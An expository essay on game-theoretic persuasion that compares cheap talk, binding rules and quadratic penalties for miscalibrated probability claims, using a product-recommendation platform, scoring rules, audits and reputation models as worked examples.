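# Persuasion When Misreporting Is Costly: Quadratic Penalties for Claiming a False Distribution

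## What a claim is and why it may not be believed

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies messages from someone who knows something to someone who must act without knowing it. The informed person usually cares what the other one does, and so has a reason to shade what she says. The early models relied on signals that were costly to send. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, traces them to work on education, where an able worker studies to show employers her ability. Later economists asked what people can convey with words alone, which cost nothing. Others asked what a speaker could achieve if she could commit herself beforehand. Persuasion with costly misreporting lies between those last two cases because the speaker may say whatever she likes but incurs a penalty when she departs too far from some standard.

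Game theorists call the informed party the sender (she) and the party who acts the receiver (he). In the example used here, the sender is an online platform and the receiver is a customer. One product in four is good. The platform knows which ones, and the customer knows only the proportion. He gains 1 if he buys a good product, loses 1 if he buys a bad one and gets 0 if he buys nothing, so he buys whenever he thinks the chance of a good product is at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 he doesn't care either way and is usually assumed to buy.) The platform earns 1 per purchase, whether the product is good or bad. Guo and Shmaya (2021) use the same numbers in an example in *Costly miscalibration*.

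The customer's belief before he hears anything, here 1/4, is his prior. His belief after a message is his posterior, and Bayes' rule takes him from one to the other. For a recommendation it reads:

P(good | recommended) = P(good) × P(recommended | good) / P(recommended)

If the platform has 100 products, the posterior probability that a recommended product is good is the number of good products it recommends divided by the total number it recommends.

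This calculation requires the platform's reporting rule, meaning how often it recommends good products and how often it recommends bad ones. The customer sees the recommendation but not the rule, so he has to guess the rule. The equilibrium assumption is that he guesses correctly. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the platform cannot do better by changing its rule given how the customer reacts, and the customer cannot do better by reacting differently given the rule the platform actually follows.

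### Three benchmarks

Suppose the platform can say anything at no cost. Economists call this cheap talk. In the example nobody buys, and the platform earns 0.

Now suppose some outside force makes the platform recommend every good product and nothing else. It recommends 25 of 100 products, the customer trusts each recommendation completely, and the platform earns 1/4 per product on average.

The platform can earn more than it would by being honest if it can publish a rule that it cannot break. If the rule is to recommend every good product and one in three bad ones, the platform recommends 25 good products and 25 bad ones. A customer who knows the rule believes a recommended product has a 1/2 chance of being good, which is just enough for him to buy, so he buys all 50. The platform earns 1/2.

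No rule earns more. The platform's messages cannot change how many products are good, so posteriors must average to the prior, 1/4. If a share r of all products sells, and each sale needs a belief of at least 1/2, then r × 1/2 cannot exceed 1/4, so r cannot exceed 1/2.

| | Products recommended, of 100 | Chance that a recommended product is good | Platform earns, per product | Customer gains, per product |
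|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | any number | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 25 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Binding rule | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last column shows that under the binding rule, the customer's 25 good purchases and 25 bad ones cancel out, so he ends up no better off than if he had never visited the platform. The 1/2 is the sender's ideal and is not especially fair or efficient.

### Why the rule collapses

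If nothing makes the rule binding, the platform will not follow it. When customers buy everything it recommends, the platform earns 1 from recommending each of the 50 bad products it is supposed to pass over, and 0 from passing it over. It therefore recommends all 100 products, of which 25 are good. The customer's posterior falls back to 1/4 and he stops buying. Full disclosure fails in the same way.

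Guo and Shmaya give a short argument that customers will not buy after a recommendation even some of the time. Suppose the customer buys with positive probability after at least one message. The platform will then send only the messages that bring the highest probability of purchase. So the customer must be willing to buy after every message he receives, which requires a belief of at least 1/2 each time. This is impossible, because his beliefs must average to 1/4.

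Sobel states the general principle that if every type of sender prefers the same action, cheap talk can lead the receiver to only one action. A type is a version of the sender defined by what she knows, here "has a good product" or "has a bad product". If the receiver would want to act differently after learning the sender's type, there can be no separating equilibrium, where different types send different messages and he learns everything. Any remaining equilibrium is effectively a pooling equilibrium, where all types send the same message and he learns nothing. Cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, where he ignores what she says and she therefore has no reason to say anything informative.

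Cheap talk can convey some information when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. The classic treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose the right budget for a public project is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to spend exactly that amount, and the sender wants him to spend 1/8 more. She cannot credibly report the exact number, because if he believed her she would add 1/8 to it. She can credibly say whether it is below or above 1/4. He then spends 1/8 if she says "below" and 5/8 if she says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the number is exactly 1/4, she wants him to spend 3/8, which is halfway between his two responses, so she has no reason to prefer either message. She prefers "below" for any lower number and "above" for any higher one. If she wanted him to spend at least 1/4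 more than the right amount, even this coarse report would not be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages in their model always divide the range into intervals like these, and that closer interests allow more informative messages.

The platform has no such shared interest, since it wants a sale whatever the quality. But the zero depends on there being one product and a yes-or-no decision. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The values of the two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the value to the buyer of walking away. The seller says only which good is better. She earns the same from either, so she has no reason to lie about it, and the buyer can believe the comparison even though he could not believe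 plain praise. The chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

### The commitment assumption

The binding rule comes from the literature on Bayesian persuasion, which began with Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts at 1/2 or above. With no information, the judge always acquits. A fully revealing investigation gets a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, although she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation that way.

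All of this assumes that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the result. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide this assumption into three parts. The sender picks her rule before she learns the state, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where it roughly holds. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals will not consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Schools announce a grading policy and stick to it. Where no such constraint applies, Kamenica and Gentzkow say, their result is still an upper bound on what a sender can gain from any form of communication. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open how close a real sender gets to the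 bound. Wolitzky considers the assumption often inappropriate.

The platform looks like one of the bad cases, because its algorithm is private and its best rule involves chance. Half of the recommended products are bad by design, so a customer who receives a bad one cannot tell whether the platform cheated. He would need the record of many recommendations. The use of chance is to be expected, since *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that the prosecutor's best investigation involves randomisation exactly when he does better with commitment than with cheap talk.

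The value of commitment is the gap between the sender's best payoff with a binding rule and her best payoff from cheap talk, which for the platform is 1/2 − 0. Several things besides a literal promise can close some or all of that gap, including a quota. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the sender can choose what she attaches each message to, but not how often she sends it. A platform limited to exactly 50 recommendations in 100 earns 1/2 whichever products it picks, so it gains nothing by departing from the rule.

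Hard evidence can also make a claim credible. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) let a sender run tests in private and show only the results she likes, but she cannot forge any. In their example, half the products are good, and the customer buys only if he believes the product is good with probability at least 3/4. The sender repeats one test as often as she can and shows a single success if she has one. Suppose that after each test there is an even chance she can run another. Because the customer allows for failures he hasn't seen, the test must be strict enough that one success would justify a belief of 5/6 if he knew it was the only test run. Allowing for hidden failures lowers his belief to 3/4, and the sender earns as much as she would with full commitment.

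### A cost in place of a promise

Often there is no quota and no hard evidence, only a claim that the sender could have made falsely. A penalty for false claims can still make the claim believable, as a binding promise would. The platform over-recommends because it gains 1 from each extra recommendation and faces no penalty. If it also faced a penalty of 1 or more, through a scoring formula, an auditor or customers who lose trust, it would have no reason to make the extra recommendation. Customers could work that out, and they would believe the recommendations they saw. In the simplest cases the platform never incurs the penalty, because the prospect of it is enough to prevent over-recommending.

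This immediately raises the matter of what it has to stray from, and economists have tried three standards.

In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the sender reports a state of the world, and her cost rises with the distance between her report and the true state. Guo and Shmaya also measure claims against the truth, but their sender announces probabilities, which they compare with how often each outcome occurs across all the cases in which she makes the claim. Under the binding rule, "this product is good with probability 1/2" is perfectly accurate by their measure, whereas "this product is good" would be false 25 times in 50. Guo and Shmaya point out that a high cost of misreporting the state pushes the sender to reveal everything, while a high cost of misstating probabilities gives her the power to commit. The platform would earn 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in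 the second.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019), the sender designs a test in public, sees the result in private, and then reports a result at a cost that depends on what she saw. For example, the platform might publish its screening procedure and then incur a cost each time it reports "recommend" when the procedure's result was "don't".

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, distinguish lying from deceiving. If Alice tells Bob that it is midnight while they are standing outside at midday, she has lied, but she hasn't changed his beliefs. In their model, the sender's penalty depends only on the distance between the belief she causes and the belief she would have caused by following the equilibrium rule.

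To apply their measure to the platform, suppose the penalty equals the difference between the two beliefs. Under full disclosure, recommending a bad product raises the customer's belief from 0 to 1. The penalty and the gain are both 1, so the platform is just willing to be honest. Under the binding rule, recommending a bad product that the platform should have passed over raises his belief from 0 to only 1/2. The penalty is 1/2 and the gain is still 1, so the platform would break the rule. Doubling the penalty per unit of belief makes the platform willing to follow this rule too. The more profitable rule needs a heavier penalty per unit because its recommendations raise the customer's belief less, so a false one is a smaller misreport.

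### What different evidence can establish

Most of the results in this field are proofs. A proof shows what follows from a set of assumptions, as the argument above shows that cheap talk sells nothing when the customer starts with a belief of 1/4 and needs a belief of 1/2 to buy. It cannot show whether real senders face a cost for misreporting, how large that cost is, or whether it grows in proportion to the misstatement or with its square, and the predictions depend on all of these. Proofs can also contain errors. Nearly four decades after Crawford and Sobel published their main theorem, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its proof and supplied a correct one.

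In a laboratory, experimenters choose the prior and the payoffs and can often see the true state, so they can measure how far a report departs from it and how much the departure was worth to the sender. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how firmly the sender is committed to her rule. Such experiments are the best way to find out whether people give up money to avoid lying when nobody will punish them. They are much less informative about firms, whose restraint may come from lawyers and repeat customers and have little to do with conscience.

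Field data come from senders with real money at stake, but the researcher rarely sees what the sender knew. Guo and Shmaya collected 2,150 listings in Cook County, Illinois, that the property site Redfin had labelled "hot homes", which Redfin defined as having at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of these listings, 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in that time. This is strong evidence that the label overstated the chance of an offer in that market during those weeks. We cannot tell from the count alone whether Redfin inflated its claim on purpose or used an algorithm that did not fit the local market.

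## Where the cost comes from: scores, audits and lost trust

Guo and Shmaya treat the cost of a miscalibrated claim as a proxy for damage to the platform's reputation, and do not model who imposes it. The cost's intensity, λ, stands for how severely someone punishes each unit of miscalibration, or for how easily outsiders can collect data. Their definition allows any continuous distance between the claimed distribution m and the true conditional distribution q, provided the distance is zero only when the two are equal. The square, λ(m − q)², is a convenient choice. Whether it is also realistic depends on who imposes the cost, which could be a paymaster who scores forecasts, an auditor who compares claims with outcomes, or customers who stop listening.

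### Payment by score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Suppose a sender claims that an event has probability m. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so she loses (1 − m)² if it happens and m² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, her expected loss is

q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)m² = m² − 2mq + q = (m − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what the sender claims. An honest sender expects to lose that much because the event is uncertain, and a sender who claims m expects to lose (m − q)² more. If her pay falls by λ for each unit of the score, her expected cost of misreporting is λ(m − q)². Experimenters who ask people for repeated confidence reports can impose this quadratic cost directly.

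For an event with a true chance of 50 percent, an honest claim loses 0.25 on average, a claim of 60 percent loses 0.26 and a claim of 70 percent loses 0.29, so doubling the overstatement quadruples the extra loss. A single overstatement can still do better than an honest claim. A sender who claims 60 percent loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while an honest sender loses 0.25 either way. She has an even chance of coming out ahead on one claim, but after 400 such claims the chance that she has lost more than an honest sender is about 98 percent.

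Other scores give other costs. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that maximises the expected payment. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, use a classical result that covers all such scores. Each one corresponds to a convex function G, and the expected cost of claiming m when the truth is q is

G(q) − G(m) − G′(m)(q − m)

This is the Bregman divergence, the height of the curve at q above the tangent drawn at m. With G(p) = p² it equals (m − q)². The logarithmic score, which charges the sender minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, leads instead to

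q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the claim from the truth. For small misstatements these costs look alike, because both are close to ½G″(q)(m − q)². The same approximation holds for any strictly proper score whose G has a positive second derivative at the truth. Lovén and Tarkoma note that some strictly proper scores have a second derivative of zero at isolated points, where the approximation fails. So the argument for a quadratic cost does not rest on one particular score, at least while the misstatements are small.

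A score doesn't remove the temptation to overstate. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the sender also gains when her report wins approval for something she wants to do, and she weighs that gain against the score. Their β is this report's λ.

The Brier score derivation assumes that the sender knows only q, but the platform in the earlier example knows which products are good. Under the binding rule, it claims that each recommended product has a 1/2 chance of being good. This claim is calibrated, yet the platform loses 1/4 on each of the 50 recommended products. It could lose nothing by saying with certainty which products are good and which are bad. A Brier contract therefore penalizes an informed sender for being vague as well as for being wrong, and a large enough λ would push her towards full disclosure. Penalizing only miscalibration requires grouping the cases by claim and comparing each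 claim with how often it came true.

### What an auditor can detect

An auditor gathers n cases in which the sender claimed m, and finds that the event happened in a share f of them. If the claim were accurate, f would still vary by chance around m, with a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n). Dividing the gap by the standard error and squaring the result gives the usual measure of evidence against the claim:

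z² = n(f − m)² / (m(1 − m))

The evidence grows with the number of cases times the squared gap. An auditor who works at the 5 percent level rejects the claim when z² exceeds 3.84. If the observed share equals the true one, q, the number of cases he needs is

n = 3.84 × m(1 − m) / (m − q)²

If the truth is 50 percent, detecting a claim of 60 percent takes 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 cases. Detecting a claim of 55 percent takes 3.84 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 380. Halving the overstatement roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

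A reliable audit needs more cases than this. The observed share is as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other, so with 92 cases the auditor has only about an even chance of rejecting the false claim. To have an 80 percent chance, he needs about 190 cases for the ten-point overstatement and about 780 for the five-point one. Guo and Shmaya's Redfin sample has 2,150 cases, enough to reject a claim of 70 percent when the observed share is about two points away.

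If the penalty is proportional to the strength of the evidence, it is quadratic, and λ rises with the sample size. That fits Guo and Shmaya's reading of λ as the ease of collecting data. But an audit usually ends in a pass or a fail, and a fixed fine for failing does not produce a quadratic expected penalty. Suppose the auditor checks 100 cases of a 60 percent claim. If the claim is true, the sender fails about 5 percent of the time by chance. If the true figure is 55, 50, 45 or 40 percent, the sender fails about 18, 53, 86 or 98 percent of the time. Overstating by 5, 10, 15 or 20 points therefore raises the risk of failing by about 13, 48, 81 or 93 percentage points. If the added risk grew with the square of the overstatement, it would be 13, 52, 117 or 208 points. The two agree well up to an overstatement of ten points, then diverge because the probability of failing cannot exceed 1.

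The cost also depends on whether the auditor tests only for overstatement or for errors in both directions. With the same 100 cases, overstating by one point raises the chance of failing from 5 to about 7.6 percent if he tests only for overstatement, compared with 5.6 percent if he tests in both directions. Under the one-sided test, the cost of even a small lie is proportional to its size rather than quadratic.

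The penalty for the same gap also varies along the scale. An auditor needs about 18 cases to reject a claim of 95 percent when the truth is 85, but about 92 to reject a claim of 60 percent when the truth is 50. High claims leave less room for chance, and one counterexample refutes a claim of certainty. Kullback–Leibler divergence reflects this difference. It equals the average evidence against the claim per case, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and it becomes infinite for a claim of certainty that is sometimes false. A quadratic penalty with a constant λ is too lenient at the top of the scale.

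A sender who faces repeated audits may still have a good deal of freedom. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who makes a forecast every period for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the process. Each period, the decision-maker compares the expert's past forecasts with what happened. If the average gap is within a margin, he takes the new forecast at face value. Otherwise, he ignores her and she incurs a fixed cost for that period.

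They illustrate the test with ten days of weather, where each day has an 80 percent chance of repeating the day before. One forecaster truthfully announces 80 percent after rain and 20 percent after a dry day. It rains on four of the five days when she says 80 and on one of the five when she says 20. Another always announces 60 or 40 percent, and it rains on three of the five days when she says 60 and on two of the five when she says 40. Both pass the test, but a third forecaster, who announces 100 or 0 percent, fails.

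The forecaster with the blurred forecasts tells the truth about frequencies while holding back information, and the platform uses the same freedom under its binding rule. Jain and Perchet prove that if the cost of failing is large enough, an informed sender's best long-run payoff equals her commitment payoff. They show that she could gain from failing on purpose, by leaving a more favourable mix of cases in the periods when she passes, but the gain is at most proportional to how often she fails, so a large enough cost outweighs it. The margin has to shrink over time to catch her, but not so fast that a truthful sender fails by chance. After one rainy day, a truthful forecast of 80 percent is already 20 points off.

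Passing a calibration test does not show that the expert knows anything, because someone who does not know the process can still produce calibrated forecasts, as Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. In Jain and Perchet's model, knowledge helps the sender by providing more information to blur in the forecasts.

Regulators might also tolerate some error instead of penalizing it. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) lets the sender's claims be miscalibrated up to a set average and assumes that the receiver trusts them. In the platform example, an allowance of 0.05 in average absolute error lets the platform sell 60 products in 100 instead of 50. It recommends all 25 good products and 35 bad ones, and claims that each has a 1/2 chance of being good. The true chance is about 0.42, so it overstates by 0.083 on 60 percent of its products, which averages 0.05 over all of them. Each further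 0.01 of allowance brings two more sales per 100 products. The share of products sold therefore rises by 2 per unit of allowance, and this rate plays the role of λ.

### Trust as the penalty

Most sellers have no scoring contract or auditor, but they risk losing the trust of future customers. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study how far that risk can replace a binding promise. Their seller meets a new customer each period. The payoffs are the same as in the platform example, but one product in three is good. With a binding rule, she would recommend every good product and half the bad ones, and sell to two customers in three. Without one, her only reason for restraint is that each customer leaves a review that later customers can read. The review matches the product's quality with probability p.

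Customers can punish a bad review by ignoring her for a while. A lie gains her 1 and draws a bad review with probability p, so the lost sales must be worth 1/p to cancel the gain. Unfortunately a good product also gets a mistaken bad review with probability 1 − p, and she suffers for that as well. Her average payoff is

(1/3) × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)/(3p)

With perfect reviews this is 1/3, the same as she would earn from complete honesty. It falls to about 0.30 when reviews are right 90 percent of the time, and to 0.22 when they are right 75 percent of the time.

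Lying some of the time doesn't help her. To follow the binding rule, she must be indifferent between recommending a bad product and passing it over, so the punishment must cancel her entire gain from recommending it. Best and Quigley prove that, apart from special cases, a patient sender can match her commitment payoff only if customers observe quality perfectly and her best rule doesn't randomize. Both the rule in this example and the platform's rule randomize.

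Two remedies change what customers can see. In the first, the seller looks at a coin under a cup before she learns the quality, and the customer lifts the cup after deciding. She recommends a bad product only if the coin shows heads, and customers punish a bad review only if it shows tails. Customers can therefore check her randomization, and with perfect reviews she earns the full 2/3. In the second, a website hides the individual reviews and shows only a good or bad rating. A good rating lasts for a long run of reviews, after which the site counts the bad ones. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed time, so the site is in effect running an audit with a fixed penalty. Customers don't know when the next count is due, so they respond to her average honesty. Chance errors mostly cancel over a long run, and her payoff comes arbitrarily close to 2/3. The published version, *Persuasion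 for the long run*, concludes that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any equilibrium the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

Customers may also be unsure how much a seller minds lying. In Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, each false recommendation costs the seller a fixed λ, which Pei writes as c. It is less than the 1 she gains from a sale, so she would lie to anyone who believed her. Customers see the whole record of recommendations and true qualities. If they knew λ, she could earn no more than the honest payoff, for the reason that defeats Best and Quigley's seller. If they don't know it, a seller with a low cost can pass for one with a high cost. When p is the share of good products and λmax the highest cost that customers consider possible, a very patient seller can earn up to

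p × [1 + (λmax − λ) / (2p + λmax(1 − 2p))]

With p = 1/4, a seller with no scruples (λ = 0) can earn about 0.42 if λmax is 0.5 and 0.49 if it is 0.9. As λmax approaches 1, her payoff approaches 1/2, the same as under a binding rule. It makes no difference how likely customers at first think it is that she is scrupulous, because a patient seller can take as long as she needs to build the reputation. A seller with λ = λmax has no more scrupulous type to imitate and earns only 1/4.

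In the equilibria Pei constructs, the seller's reputation rises when she admits a product is bad and falls when she recommends it anyway. She cannot follow the binding rule every day. Pei describes the result as a proof of concept, since it concerns one simple game and extending it would require equilibria that are very hard to construct.

In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) assume receivers think the sender might be a mechanical type who always reports good states truthfully and lies about a fixed share of the bad ones. A strategic sender can imitate that type. In the platform example, the sender would ideally lie about 1/3 of bad products. If the mechanical type lies about 30 percent of them, a sufficiently patient strategic sender earns roughly between 0.475 and 0.5 in every equilibrium. The lower figure is the payoff from the mechanical type's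 rule, 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.3.

A sender can lose very little trust by telling one lie. Suppose receivers think she is equally likely to be mechanical or strategic, and expect a strategic sender to lie about 36 percent of bad products. After a lie, the probability they give to the mechanical type falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent, because a strategic sender was a little more likely than a mechanical one to lie. If she instead admits that a product is bad, that probability rises to about 52 percent.

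A sender with a low reputation mixes honesty and lies, and tells the truth less often as her reputation improves. Once her reputation is very high, she lies about every bad state, because more honesty would add little to receivers' trust, and they still follow her advice. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal cases of firms that took liberties when they were most popular. They also find that imitating a type very close to the ideal goes badly unless the sender's reputation is already extremely high. At exactly 1/3, a customer who is certain of the type is only just willing to buy, so any doubt about her type would stop the sale.

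All of these models assume that receivers eventually learn something about each past case. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, let many lies go unnoticed. Their seller has a public score between 0 and 1. When she admits that a product is poor, the score moves towards 1. When someone catches her misrepresenting a poor product, it moves towards 0, and when nobody catches her it stays where it is. If she lies about a share u of poor products and the chance of detection is d (γ in their notation), the score settles at

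(1 − u) / (1 − u + du)

If a seller lies about half of her poor products and 30 percent of those lies are caught, her score is 0.77. Arcaklioglu and Eksin call the difference between this score and her true honesty rate of 0.5 a credibility premium. In their main example, 30 percent of products are good, so a seller who never lies makes a sale in 30 percent of periods. If customers take the score at face value, as if every lie had been caught, a seller can sell in 42 percent of periods by managing her score well. If customers know the detection rate and correct for the uncaught lies, she can sell in at most 30 percent.

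In this model, when the score adjusts slowly, a seller who builds up her reputation and then runs it down earns no more than if she held her score at the best single level, because what she gains by running it down equals what she gave up to build it. Cycles earn more only if the model includes something else, such as seasonal demand. Mathevet and colleagues do find that sellers build up reputations and then run them down. The results differ because their customers draw inferences about who the seller is, whereas Arcaklioglu and Eksin's react to a number.

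In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), buyers begin by trusting a seller's test and lose trust in it as bad purchases accumulate. If the action the seller wants does not reveal the state, buyers never learn enough to abandon the test, and the rule that is best under commitment stays best. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024), receivers see past claims but never what the sender knew when she made them. She can earn a reputation for how often she makes a claim, though not necessarily for when she makes it. This can still secure her commitment payoff if her ideal rule is the unique best way to allocate that number of claims across cases. The platform earns the same from any 50 recommendations, so it appears to fail this condition, but a slightly higher profit on good products would satisfy it.

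Disclosing a sender's conflict of interest can even reduce the damage that a biased report does to the sender's reputation, because the public expects the bias. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies panels of experts who want to look competent but find it easier to report in line with their conflicts. In large panels where almost everyone does so, the career reward for following the evidence is four times as large if the public learns nothing about conflicts as it is if the public learns each expert's conflict, and five times as large if the public learns only how many experts lean each way.

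### Which shape fits which penalty

The table compares four costs for a sender who makes a claim about an event with a true probability of 50 percent. Each row leaves out λ, so costs can be compared only within a row.

| Cost | Claim of 55% | Claim of 60% | Claim of 75% | Claim of 100% | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | Brier score |
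| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.144 | infinite | Logarithmic score; evidence per audited case |
| Absolute distance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A fixed loss for each undeserved recommendation |
| Fixed cost per false claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A flat fine; a conscience that ignores size |

If each undeserved recommendation costs the platform a fixed sum in expectation, its total cost is proportional to the absolute distance. Suppose the platform follows its binding rule but adds k more bad products, still claiming that each recommended product has a 1/2 chance of being good. It then recommends 50 + k products, of which 25 are good, so the total overstatement is (50 + k)/2 − 25 = k/2, and each extra recommendation adds 1/2. The total squared distance is k²/(4(50 + k)), which is tiny for the first extra recommendation and then grows faster than k.

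Reputation models mostly resemble this second calculation. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin, a seller with a given score expects each lie to lower it by the same amount, which depends on the chance that somebody notices. In Pei, and in Mathevet and colleagues, a recommendation is either true or false, so a misstatement has no size to square. The cost would be quadratic if the chance of discovery and the damage once discovered were each proportional to the size of the overstatement. This is plausible for numerical claims such as a predicted price or a delivery time, but none of these models derives it.

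The penalty λ(m − q)² is exact for someone who knows only q and is paid by the Brier score. When the misstatement is small, it is also a good approximation for most other proper scores and for two-sided audits. For repeated dealings it is shorthand that leaves out changes in λ. The same overstatement hurts a seller less when few customers leave reviews, or when her reputation is so high that one more lie barely lowers it.

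The shape of the penalty matters most close to the truth. Claiming 51 percent when the truth is 50 incurs a penalty of 0.0001λ under the quadratic rule and 0.01λ under absolute distance, a hundred times as much. Because the quadratic penalty on a small exaggeration is close to zero, a sender who gains appreciably from a slightly higher claim will make it.

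## Theory: claimed distributions when the cost is proportional to the distance

When the penalty is proportional to the distance, each percentage point of exaggeration adds the same amount to it, so the penalty can deter a sender from exaggerating at all. Guo and Shmaya work out this case in the most detail. In their sender's best equilibrium, she makes no false claims and incurs no penalty, but her payoff still depends on how large the penalty for a false claim would be.

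### The model

The sender knows the state and sends a message m, which is a probability distribution over the states, such as "50 percent good, 50 percent bad". Her reporting rule determines the true conditional distribution q behind each message. Miscalibration is the distance d between q and m, averaged over her messages in proportion to how often she sends them:

miscalibration = sum over all messages of P(m) × d(q, m)

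sender's payoff = gain from the receiver's actions − λ × miscalibration

Guo and Shmaya also use λ but write τ(m) for q. When λ is 0, the model is cheap talk. If the sender may only name a state with certainty and the distance is linear in q, the model becomes one of lying costs.

The penalty depends on the whole reporting rule, so a single message and a single outcome cannot show whether the sender misreported. *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (Guo and Shmaya 2018), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with two referees who write letters for job candidates ranked from 1 to 10, with each rank equally common. Referee I writes that a candidate of rank s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to s. Referee J writes "equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5" for everyone in the lower half, and "from 6 to 10" for everyone else. A candidate of rank 5 gets the same letter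 from both. Referee J's letter is accurate because the candidates who receive it are spread evenly from 1 to 5, but Referee I's is miscalibrated because only candidates of rank 5 receive it.

### The platform's payoff

Guo and Shmaya measure distance in their examples by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two states, this distance is |m − q|.

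Suppose the platform follows its binding rule, claiming a 1/2 chance of quality for 50 products in 100 and no chance for the other 50. As the previous section showed, adding k bad products to the recommended group creates a total overstatement of k/2. Each extra recommendation therefore costs λ/2 and brings in ρ, the probability that the customer buys. The platform sticks to the rule only if ρ is at most λ/2.

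The customer can keep the platform's claim true by buying only some of the time, which he is willing to do because he is indifferent at a belief of 1/2. If he buys with probability λ/2, the platform gains nothing by padding the list, and it earns λ/4 per product. At λ = 2 he buys every time and the platform earns its commitment payoff of 1/2. Any other probability would be equally good for him, but λ/2 is the highest at which the claim stays true.

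Other equilibria give the platform the same payoff. When λ is between 1 and 2, the platform can claim that a recommended product has a 1/λ chance of being good, and the customer can buy every recommended product. At λ = 1.25, for example, the platform recommends all 25 good products and 6.25 bad ones per 100, and accurately claims an 80 percent chance of quality. Recommending one more bad product would add 0.8 to the total overstatement, and the resulting cost of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 would cancel the gain. The platform earns 0.3125, the same λ/4 as before, but the customer now gains too.

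| λ | Purchase probability if the claim is 1/2 | Platform's best payoff | Most the customer can gain at that payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows because a good sale is worth 1 to each side, while a bad sale only moves 1 from the customer to the platform. Together they can gain at most 1/2 per product, and from λ = 1 upwards whatever the platform gains comes out of the customer's share. Below λ = 1 the customer gains nothing in any equilibrium. If a claim made him strictly prefer to buy, he would buy every time, and the platform would add bad products to the list because each one earns it 1 and costs it at most λ.

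Overstatement can also occur in equilibrium. Guo and Shmaya give an example at λ = 1. The platform recommends the same 50 products but claims that each is certainly good. The customer knows that the true chance is 1/2 and buys every time. The platform sells 50 products in 100 and incurs a penalty of 1/2 on each, so it earns 1/4, the same as in the honest equilibrium where it claims 1/2. But the purchases differ, since every good product now sells. Calibrated claims incur no penalty, so with them these sales would earn the platform 1/2, more than its best equilibrium payoff. No calibrated equilibrium at λ = 1 can therefore produce these sales. In cheap talk, by contrast, accurate claims can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium.

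### Why a less trusted sender uses claims further apart

Guo and Shmaya's main example has three states, in which a product is worth −2, −1 or 1 to the customer. Their probabilities are 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, so of 80 products, 10 are terrible, 40 are poor and 30 are good. A platform that could commit to a recommendation rule would recommend the 30 good products and 30 of the poor ones. The customer's gains and losses would cancel, so he would buy all 60 and the platform would earn 60/80 = 3/4.

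With a low λ, the platform does better by recommending only 50 products: the 30 good ones, 10 poor ones and all 10 terrible ones. It claims, accurately, that a recommended product is good with probability 3/5, poor with probability 1/5 and terrible with probability 1/5. The customer again breaks even.

The reason is that this rule leaves out 30 products, all of them poor, while only a fifth of the products it recommends are poor. Moving a product from one group to the other therefore distorts the claim a good deal. The distance between the two groups is 4/5, so each extra recommendation costs 4λ/5. The commitment rule leaves out 10 terrible and 10 poor products, and half of the products it recommends are poor. The distance is then only 1/2, so an extra recommendation costs λ/2.

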